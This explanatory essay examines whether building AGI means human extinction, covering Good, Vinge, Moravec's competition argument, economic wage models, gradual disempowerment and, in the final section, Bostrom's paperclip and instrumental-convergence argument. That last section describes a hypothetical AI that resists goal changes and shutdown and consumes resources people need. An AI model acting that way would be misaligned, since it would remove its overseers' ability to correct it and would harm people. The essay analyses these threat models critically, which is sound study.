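# Does building artificial general intelligence mean human extinction? The claim, the objection that intelligence is not zero-sum, and the transhumanist debate of the 2000s

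## What do the claim and the objection say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do roughly all the intellectual tasks that people can. Writers have argued for decades over whether building one would lead to human extinction. Some say it would, because people would become obsolete once machines could do everything they do, and would then die out. Others object that a gain for machines need not be a loss for people, so producing intelligence is not the same as destroying it. Transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, took up the question in the 2000s, and some of them are still arguing about it in 2026.

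### AGI, superintelligence and transhumanism

Researchers agree on the rough idea of AGI but little else. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do almost any mental task a human can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that such a system would not really be general, because the description leaves out physical skills such as walking.

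In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make AGI measurable. They define it as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range of its mental skills and how good it is at them. They took ten broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory, from a standard psychological model of human cognition, weighted each at 10%, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% would be AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores now mainly illustrate the method.

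Other researchers define AGI by different measures, such as how much paid work a system could take over or how efficiently it learns an unfamiliar skill. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several of these definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on a psychological profile or on learning efficiency. Under the economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence about jobs.

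Informed people can therefore disagree in 2026 about whether AGI already exists. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that it does in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* replies that good benchmark scores do not amount to general intelligence. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said "AGI has arrived" and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". Neither defined AGI, as the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

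The dispute over how to define AGI affects what the extinction claim can mean. If Huang and Brockman are right that AGI already exists, the claim cannot be that everyone dies on the day it arrives, because people are still here. The claim must be about a slower process or a more capable machine.

The stronger machine is a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term roughly this way in the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which the World Transhumanist Association published as a statement of the movement's views. Bostrom (2003) included general wisdom and social skills among the fields, so a program that beat everyone only at mathematics would not qualify. He also distinguished speed from quality. A human mind running a thousand times faster would be superintelligent in a weak sense. But speeding up a dog's mind would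 not make it human, and a strong superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above dogs.

In the same document, transhumanism is a movement whose members hold that people can and should use reason to radically improve the human condition, above all through technologies that end ageing and extend human abilities. Many transhumanists hope to become "posthuman", which means exceeding present human capacities so far that the word "human" no longer clearly fits. Bostrom warned against taking "posthuman" to mean that no humans remain, since a world with posthumans may still have humans in it.

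### Good in 1965, Vinge in 1993

The worry is older than the term AGI. In 1965, I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing, published a paper on what he called an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

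This argument ends with a gap in ability between machines and people, not with human extinction. Good was hopeful about it at the time, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the famous passage usually leave out both the hopeful opening and the condition.

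Barrat also found that Good had changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, written in the third person, Good suspected that "survival" in his old opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. His conclusion reversed because he had changed his view of whether people could keep control, not his idea of the intelligence explosion, which was the same as in 1965.

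Between those dates, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known name, the Singularity. He meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that technology would produce such intelligence within thirty years. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could come from AI, from computer networks that became superhumanly intelligent, from people merging with their computers, or from biologists improving the human brain.

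Vinge predicted that the human era would end soon afterwards, but he didn't treat extinction as certain. He thought the period after the Singularity could be "pretty bad", with the physical extinction of the human race as "one possibility" and perhaps not the scariest one, and he pointed to the many ways in which people treat animals. He also described a better outcome, in which humans become their own successors and treat those who prefer not to change kindly. He was much surer that the Singularity could not be prevented, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

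Calling the future unforeseeable is in some tension with forecasting a particular catastrophe in it. Bostrom noticed part of this problem: very fast change is not the same as unpredictable change, and a claim of unpredictability needs its own argument. If minds beyond the Singularity are impossible to predict, that weakens confidence in extinction as much as confidence in a golden age.

### Four different endings

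"AGI will finish us" can mean at least four things, and Vinge's essay has a version of each.

People might lose their work without going extinct. Vinge expected automation to take over increasingly high-level jobs until only a small elite did truly productive work. How everyone else lived would depend on who owned the machines and what governments did with the proceeds.

People might lose control of their future but stay alive, an outcome called disempowerment. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) reports, with some amusement, that about 600 enthusiasts at a 2007 conference in San Francisco considered whether a super-smart AI would keep humans as pets or turn the whole Earth, people included, into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. People would survive the first outcome but not the second. Bostrom described a less exotic case,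 in which the first superintelligence serves only its programmers or the company that paid for it. He called that an existential risk, his term for a disaster that ends intelligent life or permanently cripples its potential, but granted that it might not kill everyone.

Artificial minds might also replace humanity and count as its heirs, which is called succession. This could happen by force, or gradually and with consent, for instance if people transferred their minds to computers (uploading) and everyone stopped having biological children.

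The last possibility is that everyone dies. Extinction in this sense doesn't require a successor to humanity, since a machine could kill every human and then break down, leaving no civilisation behind.

The four outcomes overlap, and one could lead to another, but an argument for one is not an argument for the rest. Much of the plausibility of "obsolete, then extinct" comes from evidence about jobs, which is directly relevant to the mildest outcome but only indirectly relevant to the worst.

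### The missing premise

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, trace a path from present AI to ultraintelligence and the danger it poses to humanity, drawing on Good and Bostrom. Stripped down, the popular form of the claim runs like this:

1. People will build AGI.
2. AGI, or the superintelligence that follows it, will do everything people can do, and do it better.
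3. People will then be obsolete, in the sense that no task requires them.
4. So people will die out.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth does not follow, because step 3 is about what people are needed for and step 4 is about whether they live. No employer needs the labour of a retired person or a baby, but both usually go on living because they own something or somebody cares for them. To get from "someone builds AGI" to "everyone dies", the argument needs another premise about what very capable machines would do, or what would happen to people living alongside them.

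Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build AGI, made this complaint against the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the non-profit that had organised the San Francisco conference. He called its belief the "Scary Idea": that advanced AGI would very probably end the human race unless its builders first found a design they could prove safe. In *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, Goertzel accepted that AGI might be an existential risk. But he had skimmed everything the institute's main theorist, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the stronger belief "laid out anywhere", so readers had to construct one themselves.

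Ability alone does not establish the premise. Sotala (2007) wrote in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* that "Capability does not imply motive", and gave the example of a person holding a knife who could drive it into his own heart but does not. Bostrom similarly observed that the tallest 90 per cent of a population could in principle band together and kill or enslave the shortest tenth, but do not. He credited this to a well-organised society, but a single machine able to take over the planet might have no reason to respect that organisation. He treated that case separately, and wanted the builders to show beforehand that switching on such a machine was safer than the alternatives.

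Writers have usually filled the gap with one of three premises:

- Machines out-compete people for income, land and energy until people can no longer support themselves, an argument that the roboticist Hans Moravec made famous.
- A powerful AI is indifferent to people and uses up what they need to live, since, as the Singularity Institute put it, "human survival requires scarce resources".
- Artificial successors take humanity's place, whether or not people agree to it.

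These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. If Moravec is wrong about competition, for example, it doesn't follow that an indifferent AI would be harmless.

### Two objections that look like one

In its weak form, the objection is that extinction does not logically follow from intelligence alone. This is correct, because it is easy to describe a coherent future in which AGI exists and people survive. But a person can accept the weak objection and still put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or at 90. Bostrom, who was not opposed to technology, thought it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of some existential disaster, from AI or any other cause, below 20 per cent.

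The strong form of the objection is the prediction that AIs and people will both gain. Its defenders usually state it in terms from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each side's result depends on what the others do.

In a zero-sum situation, whatever one side gains, the other loses. If two brothers are dividing ten hectares of inherited land, each extra hectare for one is a hectare less for the other, so the two changes add up to zero. A positive-sum situation has at least one outcome in which both sides are better off. If a woman would sell her bicycle for anything above $40 and her neighbour would pay up to $100 for it, a sale at $70 leaves each of them $30 better off.

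Unlike the brothers' land, intelligence clearly isn't in fixed supply, and a machine can become smarter without making anyone stupider. But people do lose rank. Bostrom distinguished goods such as health, which are worth having whatever other people have, from "positional" ones such as height, which help a person mostly by putting others at a disadvantage. Being the cleverest species on Earth is at least partly a positional good, and humans would lose it to a superintelligence. Losing that rank doesn't in itself mean extinction, and to that extent the objectors are right. However, minds also need energy and land, and both are limited at any given moment.

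Showing that a situation is positive-sum does not settle the matter either. The neighbour could steal the bicycle instead of buying it. He would then be $100 better off and the woman $40 worse off. The combined gain would be $60, the same as from the sale, but he would gain more than he would by paying. Bostrom called economic and technological progress "a positive sum game", but he was answering a worry about rich and poor people, and he added that a bigger pie does not settle how to divide it. A few pages later he warned that a superintelligence indifferent or hostile to human welfare could cause human extinction. He could hold both views because a situation in which everyone could gain does not guarantee that everyone will.

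The strong objection also has a missing premise, which a forum exchange about Goertzel's essay brought out. One participant argued that beyond a certain point intelligence requires empathy, because a mind without it is at too great a disadvantage. Another asked how much empathy he had for an E. coli bacterium. He admitted that he had none, since he could not play positive-sum games with a bacterium, but said that an AGI that passed up such games with people would be missing tremendous opportunities. That is true only if people would still have something to offer that the AGI could not get more easily by taking it or by doing without them.

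## Does becoming obsolete lead to dying out?

Hans Moravec, who helped found a large robotics research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known argument that becoming obsolete leads to dying out, and put it most bluntly in his book *Robot* (1999). The key passage alarmed Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who tried it out on friends and then quoted it in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

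### Moravec's argument and his way out

The argument has four steps:

1. Species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors.
2. In a completely free market, robots that do everything better than people would be superior competitors.
3. Companies run by robots would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and so push up the price of all three.
4. People could then no longer afford what they need to live, and would die out.

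People starve in Moravec's story because the companies bid against each other for goods that people also need. No robot wants to hurt anyone, so Sotala's point that capability does not imply motive doesn't answer Moravec's argument, though it is a good reply to stories about murderous machines.

His earlier essays explain why people would have so little to bid with. Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, expected robots to take over food production and manufacturing while almost all humans earned a living by amusing other humans. But entertainers need paying audiences, and many people in today's audiences earn their money on farms and in factories. The robots that replaced them would not buy tickets, so money would flow from people to the companies that produce food and stop flowing back. In what Moravec called "the ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that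 nobody could buy. In this version, food is cheap but people have no money. In *Robot*, the land and energy needed to produce food also become expensive, so a small income no longer helps.

Moravec thought there was "probably some breathing room", because nobody lives in a completely free market and governments can tax robot companies to support people. In the 1993 essay, shareholders go on collecting dividends after the last worker has left, and a majority without shares would sooner change the system than let a hereditary class of owners dominate them. They could give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries, an idea from James Albus, a government automation expert. Or they could use taxes on robot companies to pay for public pensions, and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth". Moravec described the result as a long and comfortable retirement for the whole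 human race.

This retirement depends on several conditions, most of which Moravec names himself. People must keep the vote and deny it to robots. They must write obedience to the law into the software of robot companies, and keep it there as the robots change. They can't tax too heavily, or companies will move somewhere cheaper. The companies, competing for human customers, will learn enough psychology to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers". Moravec presents this as a fact about shopping, but a company that can steer people as customers could probably steer them as voters too.

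Moravec (1994) was less reassuring about the long run in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. Companies and former humans that moved into space would escape Earth's taxes and, as they redesigned themselves, its laws. Those that failed to keep up with their neighbours were "likely to be eaten", and the same might routinely happen to humans who stayed on Earth too long before turning themselves into machines. On Moravec's account, then, taxation delays what the fourth step predicts but does not refute it. Joy read him as saying that humans clearly face extinction, though Moravec was cheerful about the prospect and regarded the machines as humanity's "mind children".

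### What happened to South America's mammals

Moravec illustrated the first step with an event that palaeontologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange. South America was mostly cut off from other continents for more than 50 million years and had its own mammals, including the sparassodonts, predators related to marsupials, some resembling foxes and others sabre-toothed cats. Then the isthmus of Panama joined it to North America. In Moravec's telling, the northern mammals had slightly better metabolisms, nervous systems and reproductive systems, and eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years.

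He was right that the exchange was lopsided. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, more than half of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of North American genera have southern ancestors. But superior bodies are only one possible reason. The two continents also differed in area, habitats and the animals they started with.

The timing fits his story badly. *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* reports that mammals crossed in pulses as sea levels and glacial cycles opened and closed the routes, and that the first northern mammals arrived before the land bridge was complete. A member of the raccoon family had reached South America by about 7.3 million years ago. *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* dates the extinction of the sparassodonts to about 3 million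 years ago. Northern carnivores and sparassodonts therefore shared the continent for roughly four million years, although the earliest arrivals may not have hunted the same prey.

Palaeontologists also disagree about the cause. Some have treated the sparassodonts as a classic case of animals losing out to similar rivals. *No evidence for niche competition* found no evidence of such competition in the case of the South American sabre-tooths, and *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)* attributes the wider decline to several causes. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* considers climate change as a trigger for the migrations, so a changing environment may have both brought the newcomers and weakened the natives. Marsupials also survived, and opossums still live all over South America, with one species having spread as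 far as Canada.

Competition can still cause extinction, but this example is too weak to support a law that inferior competitors almost never survive. Moravec mentioned a better example in the same passage, the countless species that humans have affected. People unintentionally wiped out many animals by taking over their habitat. But the spread of humans also made cattle, wheat and rats far more common. A species' fate depended on whether people had a use for it, whether it could live on what they left behind, and how badly it needed the land they wanted.

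### When can two competitors coexist?

Ecologists have a standard model of competition, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s. To apply it here, let $N_1$ be the number of people and $N_2$ the number of machines. $K_1$ is the number of people that the environment could support if there were no machines, and $K_2$ is the number of machines it could support if there were no people. Each population also has its own growth rate, $r_1$ or $r_2$. The model is:

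$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = r_1 N_1\left(1 - \frac{N_1 + \alpha_{12}N_2}{K_1}\right)$$

$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = r_2 N_2\left(1 - \frac{N_2 + \alpha_{21}N_1}{K_2}\right)$$

The number $\alpha_{12}$ measures how much each machine reduces the room for people. If it is 1, each extra machine leaves room for one fewer person, and if it is 0, machines don't affect people. Likewise, $\alpha_{21}$ measures how much each person reduces the room for machines.

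To see whether people survive, imagine that machines have already filled the world, so that $N_2 = K_2$, and that only a handful of people are left. The equation for people then gives a growing population if $\alpha_{12}K_2$ is smaller than $K_1$. The same reasoning applies to a handful of machines in a world full of people. So the two coexist stably when

$$\alpha_{12} < \frac{K_1}{K_2} \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha_{21} < \frac{K_2}{K_1}.$$

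If the machines meet their condition and people fail theirs, people die out no matter how many there were at the start. Neither condition includes the growth rates, so machines can't win just by multiplying faster, though faster growth makes the outcome come sooner.

If people and machines needed exactly the same things in the same amounts, both $\alpha$ values would be 1, and coexistence would require $K_1$ to be both larger and smaller than $K_2$. This is why ecologists hold that two species with identical niches cannot coexist indefinitely. But even a small overlap can be fatal to people if there are enough machines. Suppose the Earth could support either 10 billion people or 1,000 billion machines. People would survive only if each machine took up less than a hundredth of the room a person needs.

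"Separate niches" therefore means an $\alpha_{12}$ small enough to offset the number of machines, however large. There is some reason to hope for this, because people need farmland, fresh water, breathable air and mild temperatures, while machines need electricity, metals and a way to shed heat. Moravec expected automated companies to move to places too hot, dry or poisonous for people, and eventually into space, where the vacuum kills living things but suits electronics. Until they leave, though, the niches overlap, since the same sunny field can grow wheat or hold solar panels for a data centre.

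$\alpha_{12}$ could also be negative, which would mean that machines increase the number of people who can live. Tractors and fertiliser plants have already done this. The prediction that AIs and people will both gain implies that $\alpha_{12}$ will stay negative when the machines no longer need human operators.

The model can't show whether becoming obsolete will lead to dying out. It treats the $\alpha$ values as constants, but people and intelligent machines could change what they need and what they take. It also leaves out ownership, taxes and trade, all of which people have.

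### Trading with a better producer

Economists have a reason to expect that people could live alongside machines that outperform them at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in the early nineteenth century, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing every good.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 machine parts or cook 100 meals, while a woman can make 1 part or cook 5 meals. Ignoring the cost of ingredients for now, the AI gives up 1 part for every meal it cooks, while the woman gives up only a fifth of a part. Both gain if she cooks, the AI makes parts, and they trade at any price between a fifth of a part and a whole part per meal.

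If a meal trades for half a part, she can cook 5 meals in an hour, trade 2 of them to the AI for 1 part, and keep 3. Making the part herself would take the whole hour and leave her with no meals. The AI gets 2 meals for 1 part, whereas cooking them itself would take the time it needs to make 2 parts. Both are better off, even though the AI is twenty times better than she is at cooking and a hundred times better at making parts.

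It takes land and energy to grow the woman's food and heat her home. Suppose an AI could use the same land and energy to run computers that earn 60 parts a day. Whoever owns the land and energy will want at least that much in rent. The woman cooks 50 meals in a ten-hour day and earns 25 parts, and she would earn only 50 at the highest price the AI would agree to. She can't pay the rent, so she eventually starves, even though she keeps trading with the AI and every hour of that trade benefits them both.

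Comparative advantage still holds here. She does better by trading than by not trading until the day she dies, but the principle doesn't guarantee that trade will give her enough to live on.

If she instead owns one such plot of land, she can live on it and refuse the AI's offers. If she owns two, she can live on one and rent out the other for 60 parts a day, which is more than she ever earned by cooking. Landowners get rich from the same rise in prices that kills tenants, provided that nobody takes their land by force.

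### What would people earn after AGI?

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens to wages in an economy where AGI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power ("compute"). He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality, which doesn't have to. In his model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may still be done entirely by people.

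Restrepo explains why people would not keep any of the bottleneck work to themselves, even though Ricardo's principle might seem to imply that they would. If only people did a certain bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the task would hold back the whole economy. Eventually it would be worth using compute for that task as well.

From then on, the price of compute limits what people can earn. Call $c$ the amount of compute needed to replicate an hour of someone's most demanding work, and $A$ the output that one unit of compute produces. In the long run, the hourly wage of a person who competes with machines approaches

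$$W = A \times c.$$

Employers won't pay a worker more than the value of the $c$ units of compute needed to do the same work, because a machine would be cheaper. Competition keeps them from paying less, because hiring the worker frees that compute for other uses. People who do the supplementary work that machines don't do earn less than this limit. If they earned more, it would be worth automating their jobs too.

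Because wages stop growing while compute continues to grow, labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, and that the economy's computers might reach 10<sup>54</sup> in the very long run. Even at the higher estimate, ten billion people would supply only about one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the economy's computing power. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed".

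This model clearly describes human obsolescence, yet workers as a group earn at least as much in it as they did before AGI. The proof uses a thought experiment in which a representative group of workers moves into a zone without AGI, where they produce things the old way and earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, this move cannot raise total output, so the workers must already produce and earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. Individual workers can still earn less than before, especially if AGI suddenly learns to do the rare task that made their skills valuable.

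The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo concedes that it fails if production also needs other limited inputs, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks the harm would be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. "We own these other factors just as we own labor," he writes. But "we" includes both landowners and tenants, and their combined income can rise even while the tenants starve.

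Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving to full automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. For Restrepo's results to hold, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. Thompson and colleagues also worry that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that people might then not receive the value of what they produce.

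Matthew Barnett put land into the equation and reached a much gloomier result. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which he wrote in 2025, starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \quad a + b + c = 1$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is labour (people and AGIs together), $K$ is capital such as factories, and $W$ now stands for land, which nobody can make more of. The wage is what one more worker would add to output. Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 0.6, $b$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while land and technology stay the same, the wage falls by half, and technology would have to double to restore it.

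Becoming obsolete might well lead to dying out. Barnett thinks wages could keep rising for years after AGI arrives, since AGIs would also speed up invention. But he doubts that invention can go on forever. If productivity grew by just 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, each additional AGI pushes wages lower. In an economy with only human workers, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and labour would become scarce again. AGIs could keep wages below subsistence, since they can work for as little as the cost of their energy. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

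These are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is sound if land or energy is the limit. Restrepo's optimistic result and Barnett's pessimistic one come largely from different assumptions about that limit.

### Who owns the machines?

Barnett added that he did not expect people to starve, since they might live on dividends, welfare or charity. Later that year, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argued in *Life after work* that full automation would make wages collapse but would probably also make most people "vastly better off", because wages are only one source of income. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the optimistic part of the forecast. But the distinction between wages and income is correct, and many accounts of the danger overlook it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes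 a pathway in which AI displaces people from their jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic survival needs. In a country where everyone owned shares in the machines, or drew one of Moravec's pensions, people who lost their jobs could still afford those needs.

Most people don't live in such a country. Billions own little or no capital, and many of them live in places with no AI industry to tax. Moravec expected poorer countries to catch up by offering robot companies land and raw materials at lower taxes, since the companies would no longer need an educated workforce. That could work for the first few countries to try it, but if they all did, they would drive down the taxes that were supposed to pay for everyone's retirement.

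The economic argument makes it quite plausible that people who own nothing would be ruined if governments did nothing. It is a much weaker argument for extinction, because the people who own the land and the machines would get richer.

### Drifting into dependence

The value of dividends, pensions and land titles depends on the governments and courts that uphold them. Another argument is that people would gradually lose control of these institutions.

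The most notorious version of the argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted a passage of his in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which names Kaczynski as the author only on the next page. Joy reprinted it again in *Wired*. He considered Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw "some merit in the reasoning", and his unease eventually led him to propose that humanity give up certain kinds of research.

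Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and asks who will then make the decisions. He argues that people could let machines make more and more of them because the machines' decisions work out better, without the machines seizing power or anyone surrendering it. Eventually, the systems that keep society running become too complex for people to manage, and turning them off "would amount to suicide".

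If people stay in control, Kaczynski expects the controllers to be a tiny elite that no longer needs anyone else. A ruthless elite might exterminate the masses, while a humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until they died out. A soft-hearted elite would keep people fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, but they would be about as free as domestic animals.

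The passage never describes the death of all human beings. In both of the deadly outcomes, the elite survives and somebody has to decide to get rid of everyone else. Kaczynski gives the elite a motive by calling the masses "a useless burden", but the size of that burden depends on what it costs to support them. If robot industries produced thousands of times as much as people consume, it might cost very little. Kaczynski says nobody can guess what machines would do if they ran the world, only that people would be at their mercy.

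In *Position*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a more careful argument about drift, which they call "gradual disempowerment". It requires no scheming elite, sudden jump in what AI can do or machine uprising. Economies, cultures and states now serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without them. A government has good reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content when it depends on workers' taxes and on human soldiers and officials, but less reason when it depends on taxes from automated companies. The changes can also reinforce each other. For example, rich AI companies can lobby for favourable laws while AI-made media influence what voters want.

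This directly challenges Moravec's solution, which relied on voters to protect their pensions. As evidence, he pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign labour fill the role of automation, and governments spread the wealth widely among citizens whose work they hardly need. These countries show that a state can look after people it doesn't depend on. But their rulers, soldiers and police are human, and have relatives among the citizens. Nobody has yet seen how a state behaves when machines do those jobs too.

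Some critics think that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate what people would keep. A forum post, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, calls the economic part of the case "unconvincing as stated". Humans would stop earning wages, but "(a small fraction of)" them would still own capital that brought in a large income, and superhuman AIs could invest that capital for them. The bracketed qualification is a large concession, because everyone else would depend on the generosity of the owners or the state. The point is still a strong reply to a claim about extinction, since even a small fraction of eight billion people is a lot of people.

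A related reply is that a group can lose power without losing its livelihood. European aristocrats lost most of their power as a class when industry overtook agriculture. Many went on living very comfortably, but those in Russia after 1917 did not. The outcome depended on who took power from them and what the new rulers wanted.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). In these scenarios, he argues, every change makes the next one worse, and society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, new technologies have usually provoked movements against them, and people have often had a say in whether and how to use them. Jedlička therefore expects society's path to branch, reverse or jump, perhaps because people react to the mere prospect of advanced AI.

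Jedlička is surely right that people would resist, but their success would depend a good deal on when they tried. Strikes and mutinies work because employers need workers and rulers need soldiers. Gradual disempowerment takes away this leverage, so people who wait until they are obsolete to resist will have little of it left. Jedlička also thinks the gradual scenarios underestimate the chance of major social conflict.

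### From disempowerment to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues regard humanity's permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in its own right. This fits Bostrom's broad use of "existential", but such a catastrophe could leave billions of people alive.

For obsolescence to lead to extinction, somebody or something with power would have to use up the land, energy or air that people live on, or stop running the systems that feed them, and this would have to happen everywhere. Farmers who grow their own food don't need wages, and rich owners don't need jobs, so property rights would also have to fail or the environment become unliveable. Extinction would also require that nobody with power was both willing and able to protect even a small group of survivors.

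Falling birth rates could in principle lead to extinction without any killing, but if the population halved every 50 years, it would take more than 1,600 years to go from eight billion people to one. Every community would have to keep shrinking throughout that time, because a single one that had enough children could start to repopulate the world. Moravec expected human communities to become more varied once robots supported them, with some living much as the Amish do today.

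The condition about protectors is the hardest to meet, since a rich machine economy could keep a few million people alive for a tiny part of its income. Moravec's argument about competition explains how that protection could still fail. If AI companies compete fiercely enough, one that spends anything on people will lose ground to one that spends nothing, and the kind ones will disappear. The goodwill of some machines would then not be enough, and all of them would have to be bound to protect people. Moravec saw this in 1993 and wanted the core laws of every robot company to include "police" clauses, which would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against any that broke the rules, by withholding services or even by force.

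## Would an AI that bears us no ill will still destroy us?

Moravec's argument about competition depends on an economy of rival machines, but another argument requires only one machine, which doesn't have to compete with anyone or dislike people. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) illustrates this argument with a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. This happens because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake when they designed the machine's goals.

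Sotala's *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* compares such an AI to people who burn down a forest and build luxury housing there. They have nothing against the animals, but the animals die anyway. Sotala also quotes Yudkowsky's remark, which became the argument's slogan, that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

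### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its goal, an AI will almost always do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.
3. People use resources that the AI could use, and they might switch it off.
4. A sufficiently capable AI could get rid of people.
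5. So a sufficiently capable AI will get rid of people, unless its goals give it a reason not to.

The conclusion applies to machines whose goals leave people out, and people may never build one. To show that AGI means extinction, somebody would also have to show that the AIs people build won't care enough about human survival. Most of the serious disagreement is about this step.

In 2016, Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which statements in a similar list he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of the first item too full of jargon to know whether he agreed. The ideas behind the jargon are fairly simple.

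### A clever machine with a stupid goal

The first premise is called the orthogonality thesis because it treats intelligence and goals as separate axes on a graph. Bostrom (2012) stated in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent pursues for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end.

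People can have plenty of this skill and still want something absurd. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony on a Tuesday than a slight headache on a Wednesday. He might still be excellent at planning, and could use that skill to schedule his pain for Tuesdays.

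Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood morality would want to act on it, which suggests that a superintelligence would be good. Bostrom replied that a machine could be superb at planning but lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral truths. This reply works partly because he defines intelligence without including morality. But that definition is suitable for assessing the danger, since a machine that plans superbly could be dangerous whether or not a philosopher would call it fully rational.

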